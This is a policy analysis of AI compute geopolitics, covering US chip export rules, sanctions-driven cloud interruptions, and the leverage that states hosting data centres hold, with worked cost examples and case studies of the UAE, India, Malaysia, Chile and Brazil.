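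Microsoft's home government had no part in this. The EU can regulate Microsoft because Microsoft does business there, and EU sanctions forbid making economic resources available to a sanctioned company. It is debatable whether that ban covers an Indian company's email, and Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that it first applied the sanctions more strictly than necessary. Companies facing large fines have reason to be too strict, so sanctions can interrupt services that no government meant to stop.

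The third case began in August 2025, when the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The company said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands, and that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An Israeli official said the decision did not harm the military's operations. No government had ordered Microsoft to disable the services, though employees and investors had put pressure on the company.

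### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have the best-known theory of how states use such dependence. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which carries messages between banks. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it do these things.

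Khan's case fits the chokepoint effect well. The United States had authority over Microsoft, which was the hub, and had a sanctions law to apply, so it could reach a person in The Hague who was not accused of breaking any law there. The CLOUD Act produces a panopticon effect, but a limited one, because investigators need a warrant for each case. Section 702 comes closer to the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe.

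Nayara fits the theory less well because Microsoft isn't a European company. A hub that does business everywhere is exposed to several governments, so home-state authority is only one of its customers' risks. The Israeli case falls outside the theory, which is about coercion by states, because Microsoft was applying its own rules to part of a foreign army. A government that relies on a hyperscaler therefore also depends on the company's policies.

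The theory explains why a local region does so little to reduce this dependence. A region in Lagos would move Nigerian customers' data closer to them, but the hub would stay where it is and probably gain more Nigerian customers. Farrell and Newman also expect targets to look for ways around a hub once a state has used it against them. The International Criminal Court, for example, was reported in October 2025 to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

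Three cases are too few to show how often interruptions happen, and some may never become public. These three concern email, storage and particular services, and none involved a government closing a whole cloud region or taking back its AI chips. The evidence for large-scale control over AI compute comes from export licences.

### From national quotas to headquarters

US export rules still apply to a chip after it is sold. They cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the designs and factory tools depend on American technology. They also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one. An Indonesian company that owns Nvidia chips in Jakarta may therefore need the US government's permission to sell them to another company in the city.

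Since 2025, the main question for most countries has been whether they need a licence at all. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule determined who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could go and under what security conditions. It also controlled the export of some AI models.

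The US AI diffusion rule put close allies in a first tier and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in a third. All other countries, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", were in the second tier (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy*, 2025). Each second-tier country could import about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, and could double that quota through an agreement with the US government, according to a law firm's summary (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Microsoft's licences for the UAE up to September 2025 would have used about half of a basic quota.

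American hyperscalers could apply for a special status that exempted them from the national quotas. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. The rule therefore limited how far AI compute could spread and favoured American operators within that limit.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready. In January 2026 the bureau eased its policy on licences to export certain chips to China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Commerce Department also drafted a new worldwide rule and withdrew it early in 2026. According to press reports, the draft would have tied permission for the largest orders to investment in the United States.

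Some Chinese companies seem to have taken the old rule's suspension as a chance to buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the bureau told exporters that they had needed a licence since 2023 to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centres were. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a supply-chain source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had got through. The bureau didn't require anyone to switch those chips off.

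Renting computing time remained legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling it over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to large Chinese technology companies. By late summer the administration was preparing a smaller replacement for the diffusion rule, aimed at such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

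### A licence for the local operator but not for the hyperscaler

The replacement is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, calls that unprecedented and concludes that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule.

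The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the diffusion rule and its national quotas. It instead requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

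Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence when they are the final recipient or user of the chips, but the supplier has to report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

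The table shows how a data centre's location and its operator's nationality now affect whether a shipment needs a licence, assuming the data centre has no large Chinese customers.

| Destination | American hyperscaler | Local operator |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | No licence, but reports | Licence |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Egypt | Licence | Licence |
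| Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | No licence | No licence |

The second row reflects older rules on countries of concern, which the new rule restores. In the countries in the last row, location alone does not trigger a licence requirement. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei need a licence for these chips everywhere because their headquarters are in China.

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian competitor each want 5,000 GPUs for neighbouring buildings in Johor, Malaysia. Microsoft can have them shipped as soon as Nvidia can supply them, while its competitor has to apply for a licence, wait for an answer and perhaps accept conditions. Judging by the Carnegie Endowment's estimates of what delays cost, not needing a licence could easily be worth more to Microsoft than a local tax break. Customers and lenders may also prefer the company whose chips are certain to arrive.

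The Malaysian company can still lease its land and building to Microsoft, so the rule pushes local companies further into the role of landlord.

One argument for treating American and foreign operators differently is security. The US government can inspect an American company's records at its headquarters and prosecute its managers, while a foreign operator may resell capacity through companies the US government can't monitor. IFP makes a similar case for cloud services, since a company that sells chips outright loses track of them after they are exported. But nationality is a crude measure of risk, because an honest Brazilian operator needs a licence while an American one with weak checks on its customers doesn't.

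The rule also puts pressure on the host states, because the bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing under US export controls. Chip designers in the five countries face stricter checks when they have advanced processors made at foundries such as TSMC.

### How much computing is 12 million units?

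A data centre anywhere, including an American one in Cape Town or Mumbai, now needs a licence for its chips if it provides large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

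An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 H100s

Rhodium Group's conversion of the old national quota, from 790 million TPP to roughly 50,000 H100s, gives almost the same answer. The limit is about 330 chips for Nvidia's newer B200.

At 1.6 kilowatts each, 758 H100s need about 1.2 megawatts, a small part of a modern data centre's power. They would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for high-impact models. So without triggering the requirement, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to fine-tune models or run a modest service, but not enough to train a competitive frontier model.

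Operators may struggle to tell whether they are over the limit. The count includes "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. That could describe the availability zones of one cloud region, and perhaps several regions of one hyperscaler. The bureau refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", so it is also unclear whether a provider has to add up the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers. The firm advises the industry to comment on both the threshold and the counting method.

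Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. So ByteDance could rent chips to choose TikTok videos, but its provider would need a licence to rent it the same number of chips to train a chatbot. To apply this distinction, an operator has to know what its customers are doing, or at least get assurances from them.

The change reverses much of the earlier policy on rentals, but its legal basis is still control of the chips, and it doesn't declare renting an export. If a data centre in Jakarta bought its GPUs for Indonesian customers and later gives a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing capacity, the rule treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the GPUs haven't moved. This applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that wasn't involved in the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers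 above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The embargoed group also includes countries that might use the new regions. Perkins Coie's list from January 2025 has 22 members, among them Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Lebanon, Sudan and Zimbabwe. Few companies in these countries are likely to need the equivalent of 758 H100s soon, but a Congolese company that did would face the same restriction as a Chinese company in a South African data centre.

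How much this matters will depend on enforcement. The bureau can't search a data centre in Thailand without Thai consent, and customers can conceal their identity by using companies in other countries. Its main sanction is to refuse the next generation of chips, which is a serious threat to an operator that wants to grow but less so to one that already has what it needs. Still, the effect may extend beyond what the text covers. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that suppliers and investors were pulling back from anything related to China.

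### The price of Gulf licences

In the Gulf, American companies need licences too, and the US government has used the licences to negotiate. Microsoft got its first UAE licences from the Trump administration in September 2025, when it had almost run out of compute there. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that G42 was still waiting for its own in November.

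Later that month the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each company's limit was more than four times the roughly 8,000 GB300s that Microsoft's September licences allowed. Microsoft got its licences first, but the department also allowed local companies to buy large numbers of chips.

Microsoft says the conditions included strict requirements for cybersecurity and other technical safeguards. Its binding agreement with G42, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, also requires both companies to match or exceed US standards on physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its data centres. These terms give the US government a say in who may use an Emirati data centre, even though most of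 its customers are not subject to American law.

Under the framework that the two governments announced in May 2025, the UAE also committed, as a condition, to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Reports on the first licences described this as a dollar-for-dollar match. At about $41 billion a gigawatt, matching the whole planned 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $205 billion.

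Matching also limits how far AI compute can shift abroad. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 72% of them in the United States, and the UAE installs another million at home. The American share falls to 69%. If the UAE also pays for a million in the United States that nobody would otherwise have built, the American share falls only to 70%. If American companies would have built that capacity anyway, the matching investment changes who pays for and owns it, but not where the chips are.

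### Promoting American AI abroad

The US government also promotes exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which supports packages that combine chips, data, AI models, security and applications. Groups of companies submit a package, and the commerce secretary decides whether to designate it for support.

The programme had received 78 applications by 6 July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The agency, part of the Commerce Department, named no winners and said it would review each application. Designated packages may get diplomatic support, access to federal finance and faster export licensing.

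Faster licensing may be the most valuable of these, because the federal financing is small by the industry's standards. IFP estimates that the two likely lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion to commit over six years, which must also cover roads, mines, power stations and everything else they support. The four largest American spenders alone expected to invest more than twice that in 2026. Federal loans could still make a difference in a small market such as Kenya.

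IFP recommends concentrating on countries where American and Chinese companies compete, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Since November, Brazil and Indonesia have also been on the list of countries whose own operators need licences. The recommendation and the licence requirement are consistent if the aim is for American companies to run the data centres there. IFP favours cloud services partly because they create "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", but it warns that most countries want American technology without that dependence. It adds that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reason to keep dealing with both the United States and China.

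## What leverage does hosting give a state?

A government can tax a data centre on its territory, refuse it water or cut off its electricity, which no foreign government can do. Whether these powers win the state better terms depends mainly on what the company would lose by leaving.

### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of this relationship is the obsolescing bargain, which the American economist Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host state has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has dug a mine or built a refinery, it can't move it, so the state can raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or nationalise the business.

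*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that, in this theory, local companies also learn the technology over the years, until some of them could replace the foreign investor. The state then has less to fear if the investor leaves.

The chapter *AI's Political Impact* in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) applies Vernon's idea to data centres. Once a data centre is built, a government can withdraw a tax rate it promised, renegotiate access to land or power, or introduce data localisation rules. Companies that expect this make shorter commitments and pass on fewer skills. They can also build in stages, adding capacity only while the government keeps its promises.

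### A worked example

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that an AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computer hardware and $14 billion to land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and construction labour. At those rates, a company building a data centre with 100 megawatts of server power would spend $3 billion on hardware and $1.4 billion on the rest (the "shell").

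Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* can be used to turn these sums into yearly costs. It puts the yearly cost at 24% of the price for servers and networks and 13% for the facility, which is enough to repay the investment over its life with a normal return.

Hardware: $3 billion × 0.24 = $720 million a year

Shell: $1.4 billion × 0.13 = about $180 million a year

Suppose a company needs $900 million a year to make a project worthwhile and would earn $1 billion a year after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. Before construction, the state can take at most the remaining $100 million. If a rival country's terms would leave the company $60 million of that, the first state can take at most $40 million.

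After construction, how much the state can take depends on what the company can move out of the country. If it could move nothing, as with a mine, the company would keep operating as long as it covered its running costs. The state could then take nearly all of the $1 billion a year, ten times as much as before construction.

But the company can move its servers to another country, where they should earn $720 million a year, just enough to cover their cost. It will stay only if the state leaves it at least that much, so the state can take at most $280 million a year.

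| Most the state can take in a year | No rival site | Rival leaves the company $60m |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $100m | $40m |
| After, if nothing can leave | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| After, if only the shell is captive | $280m | $220m |

Construction still strengthens the state's position, but only by $180 million a year, which is the annual cost of the shell and a fifth of the site's total capital cost.

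Moving servers also costs money. If transport and lost months of work reduced their value elsewhere by a fifth, the company would stay for as little as $576 million a year, and the state could take $424 million. But some generators and chillers can also be moved or sold, so not all of the $1.4 billion is tied to the site.

### What if the state seizes the servers?

A host state could block the lorries at the data centre gate, leaving the company unable to move its servers out of the country, just as it cannot move the building.

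A seized data center would not stay valuable for long. Epoch AI's yearly charges are consistent with a life of about six years for the hardware and twenty for the shell, at an 11.5% annual return. A state that seized the data center might collect $1 billion a year for six years, compared with the $280 million a year it could collect for twenty years if it left the owner in place. After those six years, the servers would be worn out and no supplier would be willing to replace them.

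The patient policy is worth about $2.2 billion and seizure about $4.2 billion, both discounted at 11.5% a year. Losing future chips therefore does not by itself make seizure a bad deal for an impatient government.

However, the $4.2 billion figure holds only if the site keeps earning as much as before. If its net earnings fall below about 52% of the original level, the government gains less by seizing the site than by waiting. For a government that doesn't discount the future, the break-even level is 93%.

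A fall of that size is likely because the company manages its cloud software remotely and would presumably stop doing so after a seizure, and most foreign customers would leave. A seized GPU would probably still work, so local engineers could run freely available models on it, but sales to a few ministries would be unlikely to replace the lost revenue. Other investors might also avoid the country, and the US government could refuse licences for new chips to anyone there.

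The need for replacement chips gives both the company and its home government leverage over the host state. The World Economic Forum's *AI geopolitics and data centres in the age of technological rivalry* (2025) says a data centre "is only as advanced as the components it can import". The faster chips age, the sooner the site needs to import more. In Epoch AI's model, a 1-gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if its computer equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

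*AI's Political Impact* argues that companies can credibly threaten to withdraw, and also that their capital is stuck once they have built. Both can be true of the same data centre, because a company that can't move the building can still install its next generation of chips elsewhere.

### Copper, cars and other precedents

Vernon's theory worked best for mines and oil fields in the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised foreign companies. Even then, some investors protected themselves. In Chile, the American copper company Kennecott built alliances at home and abroad before the government nationalised it in 1971, and it received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American copper company, had no local allies and received nothing. Eden and colleagues take the comparison from a study by Theodore Moran.

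Technology companies have usually done better than mining companies at keeping their bargaining position with host states. A 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin found that foreign manufacturers' bargains did not generally shift in the state's favor over time, particularly in high-technology industries. Research on India between 1973 and 1985 found that technology-intensive companies were better at keeping their position. They could offer the state a stream of new products, which it would lose if it drove them out.

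The Mexican car industry is perhaps the closest precedent for cloud regions. The government had the most leverage when foreign carmakers first wanted access to its market. The carmakers gained power after they arrived, as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Cloud companies gain power in a similar way when banks and ministries build their software on one provider's services, because a government that drives out the provider also harms its own economy.

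Eden and colleagues suggest keeping Vernon's focus on each side's goals and resources but dropping the assumption that power always shifts to the state. They describe a series of bargains over taxes, regulation and other policies. This model fits cloud regions better, since companies keep asking for land, electricity and permits as they expand.

### What a host has to offer

A host state has several things that a cloud company may want, but most of them are also available elsewhere.

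| Bargaining tool | What the state can do with it | How competition among hosts weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and water permits | Delay or stop the project, set cooling and energy rules | A neighbour offers a site that is ready sooner |
| Data residency rules | Make a local site necessary for serving certain customers | A neighbour admits data from abroad, so its own firms get cheaper services |
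| Public contracts | Guarantee demand in return for local capacity | Other governments offer larger contracts |
| Taxes | Offer relief and attach conditions | Other countries offer relief without conditions |
| Market size | Deny access to customers | Hardly at all in a large market; a company can skip a small one |
| A rival supplier | Give land or contracts to another company | The rival can also compare offers from several countries |

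In the worked example, two countries with equally good sites could each collect $100 million a year from the company if it had nowhere else to go. If one offers to collect only $60 million, the other has to ask for less to win the project. This can continue until each charges no more than it spends on roads, water and grid connections. The two countries would do better if they agreed on a minimum tax, but each could then win the project by secretly undercutting the other.

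States often compete to host data centres. *AI's Political Impact* warns of a "race to the bottom" and reports that Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Small states such as Trinidad and Tobago, Mauritius and Costa Rica also hope to attract AI data centres, according to GZERO Media (2026). Costa Rica promotes its renewable electricity. Even within the United States, secretive site selection sets states and towns against each other and limits their leverage, according to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity*.

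Competition from other countries weakens a host state's leverage less when the state is offering access to its own customers. A company can find land and solar power elsewhere, but only India can let it serve Indian banks under Indian law.

Public contracts are valuable to a provider facing uncertain demand, as the Kenyan project showed, but they put public money at risk and attract corruption. *AI's Political Impact* cites Indonesia's temporary national data centre, where investigators found that officials had rigged the tender in exchange for kickbacks. The state lost an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah (under $10 million).

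A rival supplier gives a host state leverage only if it can provide what the state needs. Alibaba and Huawei compete with American companies for ordinary cloud business, but they need US licences for advanced American AI chips. Huawei has its own chips, though supplies are limited. A host that threatens to choose a Chinese provider may therefore get a lower price for storage without getting more AI compute. The threat may also anger the US government, which controls the host's supply of advanced American chips.

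*AI's Political Impact* casts doubt on minerals and data as further bargaining tools. Countries that mine raw materials for chips seldom process them, and many developing countries' data are scattered across agencies and languages.

### Five bargains

The table compares what five governments or their courts wanted, gave and obtained.

| Country | What it wanted | What it gave | What it obtained |
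|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Advanced chips, including for its own companies | Power, land, money, security controls, investment in the United States | Licences for Microsoft and G42; construction of a large AI campus |
| India | Investment, taxable local sales and local storage of some data | Tax holiday to 2047 and incentives from individual states | Large commitments; compliance with its payment data rule |
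| Malaysia | Investment without power or water shortages; continued access to chips | Land, power and controls on chip exports | A major data centre industry; higher utility charges; no exemption from US licensing |
| Chile | Investment, and protection for Santiago's aquifer | Easier environmental rules | Air cooling; Google's return after a long delay |
| Brazil | Local access to capacity, research funding and clean energy | Relief from taxes on equipment | Conditions written into law, but only temporarily |

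Only the UAE asked mainly for chips that its own companies would control. Brazil wanted some of the computing capacity for local customers, and the other three mainly wanted the investment itself or limits on its effects.

### The UAE: chips in return for money and security controls

The UAE has had to bargain with the US government as well as with American companies. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement that would allow imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth of them, or up to 100,000, for G42. G42's later licences covered far fewer, up to 35,000 GB300s, though the two figures may cover different periods.

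The UAE could offer fast construction, a government willing to invest, and cheap energy. Investors also assumed it was politically neutral, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*. The war weakened at least that assumption.

The UAE's bargaining position may get worse as it builds the planned 5-gigawatt campus. If hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt and is replaced every six years, the campus would need about $25 billion of new equipment a year, most of which would require American licences. The UAE would therefore have a strong interest in good relations with Washington long after its initial investment.

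The matching investment in the United States adds a second dependence, because Emirati funds will be the foreign investors there and the United States will be the host. Vernon's theory suggests that the US government will be able to demand more from the UAE once those data centres are built.

The UAE's G42 can nevertheless buy advanced chips in its own name, which is rare. In many countries, the only large buyers are foreign. The UAE gained this access by paying for chips and accepting American conditions on their use, and hosting alone would probably not have been enough.

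### India: customers that no other country can offer

India has made foreign companies already in the country follow a data rule. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store their Indian payment data only in India. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because the company had not complied, and it lifted the ban eleven months later. Mastercard accepted the rule because it wanted to stay in a market of more than a billion people.

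This case is about payment cards, but it shows how a large market can give a state bargaining power after a company has entered. The central bank threatened Mastercard's future sales in India, which the company could not move to another country. Its buildings in India had little to do with the bank's leverage.

India has been more generous on tax. Its February 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that provide cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. They would have to serve Indian customers through a reseller in India, so profits from local sales would stay taxable. India would be giving up tax on business that could be located anywhere, but not on business that depends on Indian customers.

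This is a sensible way to divide the two, but the tax holiday may still be too generous. Google and Microsoft announced their commitments to India, of $15 billion and $17.5 billion, before the budget. They may have expected some tax relief, but if they would have invested without it, India gave up revenue on those projects for nothing.

Indian states also compete with each other. After Andhra Pradesh won Google's project, a minister in neighbouring Karnataka put the incentives at 220 billion rupees, or about $2.5 billion. He had a political reason to criticise the deal, but if his figure is right, the incentives equal a sixth of Google's announced investment.

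A two-decade promise raises Vernon's problem again, because a later government could cancel it. In 2012 India changed its tax law retrospectively after Vodafone won a large tax case in the Supreme Court. It repealed the change in 2021, partly because it had damaged the country's reputation with investors. Companies that remember this may value the new tax holiday at less than its face value.

### Malaysia: permits and their price

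Malaysia had the advantage of bordering Singapore, where land and power are scarce. This drew so much data-centre construction to the state of Johor that the authorities could become more selective. In 2024 a state committee began vetting data centres and rejected nearly 30% of the first applications. In 2025 the authorities raised electricity and water charges for data centres, and Johor said it would stop approving the most water-intensive types.

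Johor's experience partly supports Vernon's argument. Companies with finished buildings had to pay the new charges, and moving to avoid them would have cost far more. But electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's costs, so a moderate increase does not threaten the investment. New applicants, who had not yet built anything, also accepted Johor's terms because demand for sites was high.

Public pressure pushed in the same direction. *AI's Political Impact* reports a backlash in Johor over the speed of construction and similar opposition in Brazil and Mexico. A government can point to this opposition in negotiations to show that it can't accept weaker terms. But a government that has presented the data centres as a national achievement may find it harder than the company does to abandon a project.

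Malaysia had less success with chips. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips, after the United States raised concerns about smuggling to China. The permits gave Malaysia formal control over chips leaving the country, but their main purpose was to reassure Washington. In November 2026 the US government included Malaysia among the five countries whose own operators need licences for advanced chips.

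The United States also used trade talks to restrict Malaysia's options. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to require American cloud providers and social media companies to pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund. A host can therefore lose a bargaining tool in negotiations about something else, since tariffs on its exports may matter more to it than any revenue it could collect from data centres.

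### Chile: a court, an aquifer and one resident

Chilean courts obtained concessions from Google before it had built anything. Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, and got environmental approval in February 2020. *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026) reports that the original design would have drawn 169 litres of groundwater a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day.

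Residents and the local council challenged the approval in an environmental court. Google then proposed air cooling, and Chile's environmental agency decided the change didn't need an assessment. The council and thirteen residents dropped their complaints, leaving one resident to continue the case.

In February 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval for a Google data center. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reports that the court told Google to take account of climate change. That September, Google abandoned the original design.

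*Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) treats Google's switch to air cooling as a result of the court ruling. But Google told DatacenterDynamics that it had already submitted the change (*Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*). Pressure from the lawsuit probably mattered more than the ruling, though the ruling made it hard for Google to return to water cooling.

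Chile's national government then gave up much of this leverage. A data centre had needed an environmental assessment mainly if it stored more than 80 tonnes of diesel for its backup generators or had a power line above 23 kilovolts. A decree published in January 2026 raised the fuel threshold to 1,000 tonnes and exempted power lines of up to 2 kilometres.

A generator produces roughly 4.7 megawatt-hours of electricity from a tonne of diesel, so 80 tonnes can run a 16-megawatt site for a day, and 1,000 tonnes can run a site of almost 200 megawatts for as long. The new limit lets much larger data centres avoid an assessment if they are close to a substation.

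Google returned to Cerrillos in June 2026 with a project on the same land and for the same sum. In August a group of organisations asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile, complaining that the new procedure allows no public participation and that other parties can't appeal. In October the environmental agency decided the project did not need an assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026).

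Local opponents sometimes fail even to delay a project. In May, Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026) reported that Amazon could proceed with a site north of Santiago after a court rejected appeals over a planned power line.

The Cerrillos residents saved a great deal of groundwater, but neither the lawsuit nor the ruling gave Chile any say over the computers inside the building. The case also shows that a state doesn't bargain as a single party. A court and one resident were strict, while the ministries wanted investment, and Google could wait for the rules to change.

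### Brazil: tax relief with conditions

Brazil tried to secure some of the computing capacity for its own market. In September 2025 the government created Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, companies had to make at least 10% of their capacity available to the Brazilian market, use clean energy, meet a strict limit on water use, and invest 2% of the value of their equipment purchases in Brazilian research and development.

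For the 100-megawatt site in the worked example, the capacity condition would cover 10 megawatts. The research condition would bring in $60 million if it applied to the full $3 billion of hardware. Both are modest compared with the cost of the project, but most countries attach neither condition to their tax breaks.

The capacity condition is weaker than it looks. A company that offers 10% of its capacity to Brazilians at the normal price gives up little, particularly if they would have bought that much anyway, and a university that can't afford that price gains nothing. To check whether a company complied, the government would also need reliable records of the company's total capacity and who used it.

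Because the scheme's relief applies to equipment, a company needs it again whenever it replaces its chips. The replacement cycle usually strengthens the supplier, but here it gives the host another chance to enforce its conditions every few years.

Attaching conditions to tax relief gives a state leverage only if the scheme lasts. Brazil's government created Redata by a provisional measure, which expired in February 2026 because Congress had not made it permanent. The lower house passed a bill to revive the scheme, but the Senate didn't vote on it before the deadline. Companies deciding whether to build couldn't rely on the relief, so the government couldn't rely on it to get them to accept its conditions.

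### How far does the comparison with oil go?

Governments faced similar problems with foreign oil companies in the twentieth century. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares those companies' methods in the Middle East with the way technology companies now sell "sovereign AI". It focuses on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence.

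The oil companies worked under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to look for oil in a large area and sell what they found. The state got royalties. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, calculated these with complicated formulas. Yew and colleagues argue that the formulas turned a political dispute about who should control the oil into a technical one about how to divide the money.

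They also find a parallel in public relations. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership for national development. This suited the monarchy, which used the company's technology and account of Saudi history to extend its own authority. Governments that announce a sovereign AI project with Nvidia can also gain prestige, even if they have little control over the result.

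The comparison is most useful on skills. When oil states took formal ownership in the 1970s, many still couldn't check or replace the foreign companies' work. British companies had trained local workers to be productive, but few of those workers had learned to run an oil industry. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a country absorbs, and distinguishing general skills from training on one supplier's products.

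Nvidia, for example, has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. The training is useful, but some of it applies only to Nvidia's tools. A licence for Nvidia's business software starts at $4,500 per GPU a year. For 3,000 GPUs, as many as Cassava has in South Africa, that would be $13.5 million a year at the list price. Users can avoid the fee by using free software if they have engineers who can run it.

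Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with oil is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy a resource that was already there, while AI companies say they are bringing one. Oil is also tied to particular places, whereas a company can build a data centre almost anywhere with power and a cable connection.

Hosting data centres gives a state less leverage than exporting oil does. A state that nationalises a data centre gets chips that lose value every year, whereas the oil in a nationalised field does not become outdated. Oil exporters were also few enough to coordinate production and prices, which made them powerful in 1973. No group of data centre hosts has that kind of control, because the scarcest input, chips, comes from Taiwan under American export rules.

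For a state that hosts a cloud region, Iran in 1951 is a better parallel than the oil exporters in 1973. When Iran nationalised its oil industry, British technicians left and Britain organised a boycott. Iran had the wells and one of the world's largest refineries, but it could not sell the oil or easily replace the technicians, and output fell by more than 90% within two years. A government that seized a hyperscaler's region would face similar problems, and its chips would also be ageing.

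### When hosting gives real influence

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more optimistic about hosting, arguing that the countries where companies build AI data centres will shape who controls AI, "what values it contains" and how people use it. This may be true of the United States, which has the data centres, the companies that run them and authority over the chips. The five cases give much less support to the claim for countries that have only the data centres.

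The host countries' governments and courts had the most influence over local matters, including water use, utility prices and the storage of payment data, and some influence over money. The power to permit or tax a foreign company's data centre did not let the state in any of these cases decide which models the company trained there or which customers it served first. The UAE gained control over some chips, but it did so by buying them through G42.

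Cutting the power is the most direct way for a host state to affect what the chips do. In the worked example, every day without power costs the company about $2.7 million in net earnings, so an outage of just over five weeks would wipe out the $100 million annual surplus. But cutting the power only stops the chips and doesn't let the state assign them to its own researchers. It would also cut off any local hospitals and banks that use the site.

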